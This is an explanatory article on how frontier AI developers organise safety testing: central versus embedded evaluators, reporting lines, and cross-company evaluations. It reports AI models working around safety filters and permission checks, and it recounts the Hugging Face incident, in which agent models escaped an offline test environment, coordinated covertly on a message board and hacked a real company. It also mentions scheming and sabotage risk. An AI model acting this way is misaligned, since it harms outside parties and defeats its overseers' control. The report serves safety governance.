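# Central safety teams and distributed evaluation at large AI developers

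## What safety teams do inside an AI developer, and the ways to arrange them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). These companies employ people to test whether new models are dangerous and to develop protections against the dangers they find. Some developers put these people in a separate safety department, others spread them among the teams that build models and products, and several have switched from one arrangement to the other. The choice affects the quality of the tests and how the company responds to a bad result shortly before a launch.

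### One model, from training to release

Most of the work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, documents a sequence of these tests. Both names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and blocks less.

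Anthropic's staff began testing the model before training ended. They took copies, called snapshots, at several points and tested more than one, so that the final judgement could draw on the trend as well as on the finished model. They also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers need such a version because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen will score poorly even if it knows a lot about it. Refusals lowered the scores on several of the biology tests, so Anthropic reported results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and a test without it can make a dangerous model look safe.

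Tests for dangerous capabilities usually come with thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons Anthropic uses two. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could stand in for the handful of world-class specialists whom a team would need to develop a new weapon. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed in kind and in direction:

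- On two long automated virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.
- Biology experts who probed the model gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts put it level with a knowledgeable specialist; a third gave it a zero.
- Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'.

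Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold and judged that it fell short of the higher one, "with some uncertainty".

Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do, whether or not someone has asked it to do harm. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, but less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Staff also monitored the model's work inside the company. It worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, apparently to complete the user's task.

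Testing safeguards is logically the last step, though it often doesn't happen last. These tests examine the protections around the model, such as a classifier that screens exchanges and blocks dangerous ones. Testers try to get past the safeguard (a successful attempt is called a jailbreak) and count how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1, and it accepted that the cybersecurity classifiers would continue to block some legitimate work.

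To turn such results into decisions, developers write a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a table that matches capabilities to planned protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with a published framework, using versions from late 2025. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's introduction to its own compliance document. New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also build on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

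A framework rarely settles a case by itself. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. When the next Claude model came out, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, wrote: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz (2026) added in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this mostly leads to good decisions, but rejected Anthropic's verdict on the threshold for automated AI research. Because so much is left to judgement, the position of the person judging matters a good deal. It would matter less who ran the tests if fixed pass marks decided everything, though it would still matter some, since more effort at elicitation raises the score.

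A release decision usually covers more than whether to release the model. For the September model, Anthropic also decided which safeguards to apply and who would get the version with fewer of them. Anthropic reports that outside evaluators contributed to the launch decision, although its own staff ran most of the tests. Along with the model, the company published a system card, which reports on the model's testing and safeguards. It also issues risk reports that cover all its models, on a separate schedule.

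After release, safety teams turn to monitoring. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include live classifiers, payments to outsiders who report flaws, intelligence on would-be attackers, and ways to respond quickly to a new jailbreak. Later evidence can also change an earlier judgement. Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The time between releases is also short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the model described here.

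### Four roles

"The safety team" in public debate can mean people doing any of four jobs.

Building includes training the model, making the product, and making the safeguards. Safeguard work is easy to overlook as a kind of building because the people who do it usually have "safety" in their job titles. An engineer who trains a classifier and then measures how well it works is evaluating their own work, as a model team does when it tests its own model.

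Evaluation involves designing and running tests and interpreting the results. Whoever makes the release decision can approve the release, attach conditions to it or hold it back. Evaluators may make recommendations, but these don't count as decisions if an executive can override them.

Checking, the job that outsiders most often leave out, means examining whether the other three were done properly: whether the tests could have caught the danger, whether the safeguards on paper exist in practice, and whether the people who approved the release followed the company's own policy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides these checks into those on the model, those on the technical systems around it and those on the company's governance. In its analysis, checks on the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go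 out of date fastest and delay releases most. People outside management can do part of this work. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes similar distinctions. In the passages reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of developers, the Code requires signatories to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable. A separate measure requires them to assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code does not specify which department should hold each responsibility.

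### Three arrangements

The arrangements differ mainly in who evaluates. A *central safety team* is a unit separate from the model and product teams that runs or directs safety evaluations for the whole company. In *distributed evaluation*, people placed in the model or product teams run the tests, or the company divides the tests among risk areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, with no single owner. *Hub and spoke* combines the two approaches. A small central unit sets the standards, and people placed in other teams apply them.

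| Role | Central team | Distributed evaluation | Hub and spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Model and product teams | Model and product teams | Model and product teams |
| Evaluating | One separate unit | Staff inside the building teams, or one group per risk area | Staff inside the building teams, to the hub's standards |
| Deciding on release | Executive or committee, from one unit's report | Executive, committee or product head, from several teams' reports | Executive or committee, from results the hub has compared |
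| Checking | Internal audit or outsiders, with one unit to examine | Internal audit or outsiders, with many teams to examine | The hub checks the spokes; audit or outsiders check the hub |

These are typical cases, and real companies mix them. A central team may borrow engineers from a product group for a month, and a distributed arrangement may have a coordinator whom everyone treats as the head of safety.

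### The three lines model

Other industries have faced the same question, and many adopted a scheme called the three lines of defense, or the Three Lines Model in its current version. Its origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the first line is the people who provide the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line helps the first manage those risks, and also monitors and challenges it. Management runs both of these lines. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines the first two lines, and answers to the board of directors.

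In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applies this model to an AI developer. Research and product teams form the first line. Responsibility starts with the lead of each project and rises to one senior executive, because splitting it between several tends to dilute it. Risk management and legal staff form the second line, under a chief risk officer. An audit team reporting to the board's audit committee forms the third. Schuett argues that outside directors need the audit team as an ally in the company that does not work for the executives, because they work part-time and depend on what executives tell them.

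Safety researchers land in an unexpected place in this scheme. Schuett's sample organisation chart shows a head of alignment (research on making models behave as intended) leading a research team in the first line, among the people who take the risk. Schuett also advises against handing second-line duties to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see risk management as their responsibility. The exception he names among the smaller labs, which mostly had no dedicated risk team, was OpenAI's Preparedness team, then new. (The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

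Evaluation belongs to more than one line. For Schuett, the builders use evaluations to estimate the risks they own, while the second line contributes expertise in how to test for dangerous capabilities. The model therefore doesn't settle whether a developer should centralise its testing, but it can be used to classify a team's work. A central safety team is doing second-line work when it challenges the builders' results. If it spends most of its week building safeguards for the next launch, it is doing first-line work, and someone else ought to challenge it.

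In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The closest evidence is about internal audit alone. It includes a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the study measured only perceived risk. Schuett adds that results from other industries may not apply to AI developers because they focus so heavily on research, and that how a company implements the model probably matters more than whether it adopts it.

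### Close to the builders or at a distance

Evaluators who work alongside the people training a model know more about it. They hear why a score fell between two snapshots, can get a helpful-only version without a formal request, and can raise a problem while there is still time to change the training. Evaluators who work separately lose most of these advantages, but they are freer to report bad news because the manager who sets their pay and promotion is not responsible for the launch date.

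The standard criticisms of the three lines model concern both ends of this trade-off. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 critique Schuett summarises, found that second-line staff often work too closely with the people pursuing profits and adopt their appetite for risk, and that they often lack the skill to challenge the first line. Moving them further away may ease the first problem but is likely to worsen the second. Zhivitskaya noted that overseers may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This problem is worse for outside auditors. Schuett warned in the 2022 preprint of the same article, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, that they may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and that their audits usually cover only a single point in time. Gomez and colleagues note that auditors who see more technical detail can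 give better assurance, but that each extra person with access is a security risk, and that keeping the work in-house to limit that risk raises doubts about independence.

A hub-and-spoke arrangement is meant to provide both benefits by placing evaluators among the builders but having them work to standards that the builders did not write. It can also leave an evaluator with two managers, and a problem with nobody responsible for it. Schuett quotes a warning from the literature on banks and other firms: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

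A company can centralise some of the four roles and distribute others. It can distribute the evaluations and centralise the decision, so that each product team tests its own model and a single committee approves every release. The committee then has authority, but the tests it compares may vary widely in rigour, and it may never learn of a danger that neither of two teams considers its responsibility. Or the company can centralise the evaluations and leave the decision to the head of each product. The evidence is then more consistent, but the person making the decision has the most to lose from a delay.

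## Dividing up the evaluation work

A developer can miss a danger in its own model because its testers don't find it, or because they find it but don't get word to someone who understands it and can act. Moving evaluators closer to the model team tends to make dangers easier to find but harder to report, so where to put evaluators depends largely on which failure is more common. Good measurements of this are lacking, but it is fairly clear how an evaluator's position affects the work.

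### What changes with the evaluator's position

Evaluators outside the model team depend on what it tells them about the training. In a survey response reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. The summary in the model card did not mention these changes. An evaluator working beside the training staff could check whether they were minor. Evaluators outside the team can still get early access to models. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates, according to its answers to an earlier Future of Life Institute survey. Knowledge of the training is harder to share, because people outside the team often don't know what to ask for.

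Elicitation requires some of the same skills as training. One demanding form is to train the model further on the dangerous task and see how good it gets, which requires people who can run a training job. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it did not do this for GPT-5.5. It tested helpful-only versions instead, which it considers appropriate for a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) it does not release. It did train gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, on biological and cyber tasks. A model team has the engineers for this work and knows its own model's quirks. A central team gets more practice because it does the work on every model, and it can reuse techniques that worked on earlier ones.

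Evaluation requires subject expertise, which is a reason to divide the work by risk area. Someone who can judge an answer about virology usually cannot judge a software exploit. An OpenAI spokesperson described such a division to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), with separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Outside testers specialise too. For o3, OpenAI listed Pattern Labs for cybersecurity, Apollo Research for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims), and METR for autonomy and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend), though the UK's institute covered several areas.

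Standards are harder to keep consistent when more groups run evaluations. If the biology group reports a moderate risk and the cyber group a high one, an executive can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the testers. A central team can apply one standard throughout, which makes the results comparable, but any mistake in that standard then affects every result.

Some risks span several areas. In survey answers that date from early June 2026 at the latest, OpenAI said that a model with a tendency to copy itself out or sabotage research could plausibly succeed if it also had strong hacking skills and could work alone for long periods. Three groups might each study one of these properties and report nothing alarming. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of areas. Going from three areas to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen. A shared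 boss, such as OpenAI's head of safety, can assign the combinations to someone, but has to identify them first.

Embedded evaluators are usually faster because they can test a new snapshot the day it appears, while a central team that serves several model teams has a queue. The queue matters more as releases come closer together, though the testing time before a launch also depends on who sets the date. Delay matters even before release, because a company's staff may be using the model before testing is finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on its model after the company had deployed it broadly to its own staff.

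The last mechanism is the temptation to stop testing once the result is convenient. A low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Suppose one serious elicitation attempt has a 40% chance (an invented figure) of bringing out a capability the model has. One attempt then misses it 60% of the time, three independent attempts 22%, and five 8%. A team with a launch date has a reason to stop after the first low score, even if everyone on it is honest, because the result looks fine and there is other work to do. A central team has less reason to stop there, but if alarming results raise its standing in the company, it may be too slow to look for errors behind a high score. Fixing the number of attempts in advance helps with both problems.

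### A worked example

These mechanisms pull in different directions, and some arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to see. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a central team finds 60% of a model's dangerous capabilities and reports 95% of what it finds to the decision-makers. Evaluators embedded in the model team find 85% because they have better access, but they report only 60% of what they find, either because their manager wants to launch or because they don't realise that what they saw was important. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of dangerous capabilities that the decision-makers hear about, which is 57% with the central team and 51% with the embedded evaluators.

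| Arrangement | Finds | Passes on | Share that reaches the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | 60% | 95% | 0.57 |
| Embedded evaluators | 85% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Both, failing independently | – | – | 0.79 |
| Both, with one capability in five invisible to a shared test suite | – | – | 0.63 |

The central team passes on more problems overall, although it finds far fewer. If *f* is the share of problems found and *p* is the share of those passed on, with *c* for central and *e* for embedded, the central team passes on more when *f*<sub>c</sub> × *p*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *f*<sub>e</sub> × *p*<sub>e</sub>, or equivalently when *f*<sub>c</sub>/*f*<sub>e</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>e</sub>/*p*<sub>c</sub>. Here the central team finds 71% as many problems as the embedded evaluators, who are 63% as likely as the central team to pass a finding on. Because 71% is greater than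 63%, the condition holds.

The central team's lead is small. The embedded evaluators would pull ahead if they passed on a little over 67% of their findings instead of 60%, or if the central team's find rate fell below about 54%. To choose between the two on these grounds, a company would need to know its own rates to within a few percentage points, and it is hard to see how any company could today.

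In theory, using both arrangements catches more capabilities than using either alone. The combination misses a capability only when both arrangements miss it, so if their misses are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.51), or 0.79. If the embedded evaluators reported only capabilities that the central team had also reported, adding them would leave the rate at 0.57.

A shared test suite is one likely reason for failures to coincide. Suppose both groups use the same tests, and those tests miss one capability in five. The find rates must then apply only to the other four-fifths, since neither group can find 85% of all capabilities when its tests miss 20% of them. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0.79, or 0.63. More staff won't find the missing fifth unless someone writes tests that cover it.

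Two teams also cost more than one. If the company has to split a fixed number of staff between them, each group will probably catch less than it would if fully staffed. With the original figures, the two groups together still catch more than a fully staffed central team if the split lowers each group's catch rate by less than about 36%.

The hub-and-spoke model is instead meant to let embedded evaluators report as freely as a central team. If that worked perfectly, a single set of evaluators would find 85% of problems and pass on 95% of those, for an overall rate of 0.81, slightly better than the two separate groups. But this margin is also thin, because the embedded evaluators would have to pass on at least 93% of what they found just to match the two groups. Evaluators whose daily colleagues are all waiting to launch may not manage that, regardless of the hub's rules.

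The example counts every dangerous capability as equally serious. It leaves out false alarms, which use up decision-makers' patience and may make them less likely to act on the next report. It also leaves out timing, although a report that arrives after launch is worth much less. Finally, it treats finding and reporting as separate, but people who expect their managers to ignore a result probably look less hard for it.

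Companies could estimate the find rate by planting problems and seeing who notices them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. A developer could give the same model to a central team and to embedded evaluators and compare their results. The pass-on rate would be harder to test, because people who know they are in an exercise don't have to worry about delaying a launch.

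### What companies disclose about their testers

The survey for the 2026 index asked each developer to name its technical safety teams, describe what they do and say how many full-time researchers and engineers they have. Five companies returned it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks.

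OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for Safety Systems and Mia Glaese for Alignment, and listed eight "subteams and projects" under them, with separate entries for preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. Anthropic listed groups for alignment science, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red teaming and safeguards, "and more". Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. The published table does not describe any teams at Google DeepMind.

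These answers suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work among several specialised groups, while Meta keeps more of it together. Team names don't show who designs a given test, who runs it, or whether one group may see another's results. Without headcounts, an outsider also can't tell how well staffed each risk area is. The answers go out of date quickly too. The survey's evidence cutoff was June 3, and TNW reported that by mid-August Heidecke had left and OpenAI was describing a different set of leaders.

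Among the companies that didn't answer, Alibaba Cloud divides safety between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, so the grades don't show whether one way of dividing the work produces better tests.

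Anthropic has sometimes named the individuals involved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's deployed models might act against human interests on their own initiative. The report lists its four authors and, separately, two internal reviewers, and Anthropic published the internal review along with one by METR. Readers can therefore see who made the argument and who was responsible for checking it. The internal reviewers were still colleagues of the authors, but naming them puts their personal reputations at stake, which crediting an unnamed "safety team" would not do.

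### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its own models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The tests looked for concerning behaviour in deliberately difficult situations and did not try to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

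OpenAI's tests gave a mixed picture:

- The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On a test of guarding a secret password, both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000.
- They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.
- On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.
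- On scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Letting a model reason before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse.

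The result for o4-mini is the most interesting one for a company that relies on a single team. The model, a reasoning model, looked strong in OpenAI's jailbreak tests and weak in Anthropic's misuse scenarios. VentureBeat's summary of the exercise, that reasoning models resist jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 are susceptible to misuse, doesn't account for this weakness. The two sets of tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only one set would have misjudged the model overall.

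Some of the differences came from how the tests were developed. For one set of OpenAI's conversations, human testers had developed the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and staff then replayed those prompts word for word to the other models. OpenAI concedes that this doesn't allow a strict comparison, because the other models may have weaknesses that the prompts don't test. Any team that has spent years on its own models will have a similar problem, because its tests are based on failures it has already seen. A good score may mean only that a new model avoids those failures.

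Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI had not made a priority, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and a category called "Spirituality & Gratitude". OpenAI said these helped to check that its models behaved well in less conventional situations. It also said that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one team's tests leave gaps, but weaker evidence that serious problems went unnoticed as a result. OpenAI did not count how many of the problems were new to it, which would have helped to test the independence assumption in the worked example. Two teams in the same company would presumably overlap more, since they share tools, models and colleagues.

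Testing another company's models also had drawbacks. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a public interface and knew Claude less well than its own models. It had to drop some tests because the two companies structure their instructions differently. In one jailbreak scenario the automatic grader made mistakes, and once OpenAI allowed for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3. A tester who knew Claude better might have spotted such errors sooner, though one who wanted a competitor to score low might not have looked for them.

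### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They reached it anyway, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

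To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, so the test itself contributed to the danger. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Evaluators who remove safeguards to get an accurate score therefore also have to contain the model, which requires security staff as well as people who understand models.

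OpenAI built and ran the test environment, so the company was clearly responsible. Within the company, several groups each had part of the problem. OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
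| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to the evaluation and its message board | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Incident responders investigated after a shared service failed | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Security staff followed up another alert | They stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face |

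OpenAI understood what was going on about ten weeks after the agents' first message to one another, sent on May 12, and about eight weeks after its internal team first noticed the activity. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and three days later it discovered that the intruders were its own models.

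In the terms of the worked example, this was mainly a failure to pass on information. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board twice by the end of June, but the company says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of detection and response when they dealt with the failure of July 5. They treated that failure as a security problem, which it was, and fixed the security holes they knew about. The models' secret coordination was a question about their behaviour, and no group seems to have dealt with it. OpenAI similarly explains that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take people from several specialist teams.

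Uneven standards also contributed to the incident. Before it happened, OpenAI had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these covered many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers conducting the evaluation. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour when it already knew what had happened.

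The Financial Times dated the disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team to after the attack, so the break-up shouldn't be blamed for the incident. If anything, the timing is evidence against relying on a central team alone, because OpenAI had a unit for assessing catastrophic risks throughout the weeks when it missed the signs. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

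To improve detection, OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. This applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the incident. OpenAI also plans to run behavioural tests on models that it uses only internally. A testing programme built around releases could have missed the research model altogether.

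OpenAI is centralising its response to incidents. Monitors now send alerts to both research and security staff, with a target of 30 minutes after the worrying activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, by contrast, they had to find a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must join a response, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. But its evaluation work remains divided among separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, so the next warning sign may still turn up first in a group that has no reason to think it important.

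## Deciding whom safety staff answer to

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. In the worked example, embedded evaluators passed on 60% of what they found and the central team passed on 95%, partly because their managers wanted different things. A company can narrow that gap without moving anyone by changing who manages the embedded evaluators. But an evaluator with a sympathetic manager may still depend on the launch team for computing power or for getting results to the people who decide.

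### What makes an evaluator independent

Pay and promotion matter most where a result is open to interpretation. Suppose a hypothetical test has 50 questions, and a model counts as dangerous if it gets 60% right. The model gets 26 clearly right and 14 clearly wrong, and the other 10 answers are borderline. A grader who accepts three of those reports 58%, while one who accepts seven reports 66%, and both could defend their grading in good faith. An evaluator whose next promotion depends on the launch manager may settle the doubtful answers in the launch's favour without noticing, and one whose manager earns credit for finding dangers may lean the other way. Real margins can be this small. On one virology task, Anthropic's September model passed the company's notable mark by 0.01.

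Evaluators also need money and computing power, which the training teams want too. In the earlier elicitation example, five attempts miss a capability 8% of the time, but two would miss it 36% of the time. An evaluator with resources for only two may truthfully report that neither found anything. A public promise doesn't guarantee those resources. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a later Fortune report that the team never got what OpenAI had promised. Superalignment did research rather than release testing, so the shortfall doesn't show that any evaluation was wrong. It would be safer to set aside the evaluators' share before a training run starts,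 when nobody knows yet whether the results will be inconvenient.

If the executive in charge of launches can dismiss the head of safety, the head of safety must choose which disputes to pursue, and may drop a moderate concern in order to be heard on a serious one. Each choice can be sensible, but the people making release decisions hear about fewer moderate concerns, including some that would have turned out to be serious. EU banking law addresses this problem by requiring a bank's board, in its supervisory role, to give approval before the head of risk management is removed. No frontier developer appears to have published an equivalent rule for its head of safety.

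Dismissals lower down can affect the people who stay. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the three said it was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that everyone still there was "left guessing where the line is". Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, staff who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired will probably avoid more conversations than the company wants. The letter is weak evidence of how widespread fear was among remaining staff, since all three had already left and were disputing their own dismissals.

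A manager who reads results before the decision-maker does can distort them just by asking good questions. The manager will question an alarming score much more closely than a reassuring one, asking whether the grader malfunctioned or the model had seen the answers in training. If errors in both directions are equally common, the manager will then catch more of the errors that made the model look dangerous than of those that made it look safe. Sending the first full version to the manager and the decision-maker at the same time would prevent this, but the decision-maker would see more false alarms.

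A direct route to the board matters because findings otherwise reach it through a series of summaries. Each manager shortens the summary from the level below, and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut. By the third summary, "we could not rule this out" may have become "we found no evidence of this".

Access to senior executives doesn't help safety staff much if those executives are also responsible for the schedule. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The executives, who could act on the warning, replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

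At OpenAI, such a warning would reach the board through the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The independence of that route depends on who serves on the committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its four members, as Aaron Holmes reported in The Information; he left it that September. Contact with directors also does not guarantee that staff will keep their jobs. Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI fired in October, had been discussing his work with board members and senior executives, according to the letter.

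### OpenAI puts safety under research

When OpenAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems and Mia Glaese led Alignment. On July 10, 2026, Wired first reported that OpenAI was combining the two reporting lines, in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), based on a staff memo by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

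Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left the post. His work included evaluations for dangerous capabilities, so the change affected the people who test models as well as those who build safeguards. Zeff reports that Heidecke left after the reorganisation but gives no reason.

In the memo, Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and had cut the time between releases, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". That same week OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Chen gave Wired a second reason, saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

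Putting research and safety under one manager has plausible advantages. That manager can quickly settle a dispute over staff or chips that two department heads might have to take to their boss. A safety team that is present during training can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Separation can also damage relations between the teams. After OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group in 2024, several AI safety experts told Holmes that separating them might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who see safety staff as opponents are unlikely to volunteer what they know about a model.

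These arguments are mainly about finding and fixing problems, but critics of the merger worried about what happens when a problem threatens a launch. The critics, whom The Next Web doesn't name, argued that safety staff who answer to a research chief are less independent and less able to delay a launch than staff with their own reporting line to the top of the company.

That leverage comes largely from who hears about a disagreement. If research and safety have separate heads who can't agree, the dispute goes to an executive above them, who hears both sides. If both teams report to Glaese, she can settle it herself, and the people above her may never learn about it. She wouldn't have to suppress anything, because settling disputes between her teams is part of her job. Her background in alignment probably makes her more receptive to safety concerns than most research managers, but her successor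 will have the same authority and may not have that background.

The change may have been smaller than it looked. OpenAI had already made Chen responsible for advancing both capability and safety in March 2025, according to its *Leadership updates* (2025). If Heidecke reported to Chen, the merger put capability and safety under a shared manager one level lower, Glaese instead of Chen. Zeff doesn't name Heidecke's previous manager. It is also unclear how many people moved. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, spread over several groups, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

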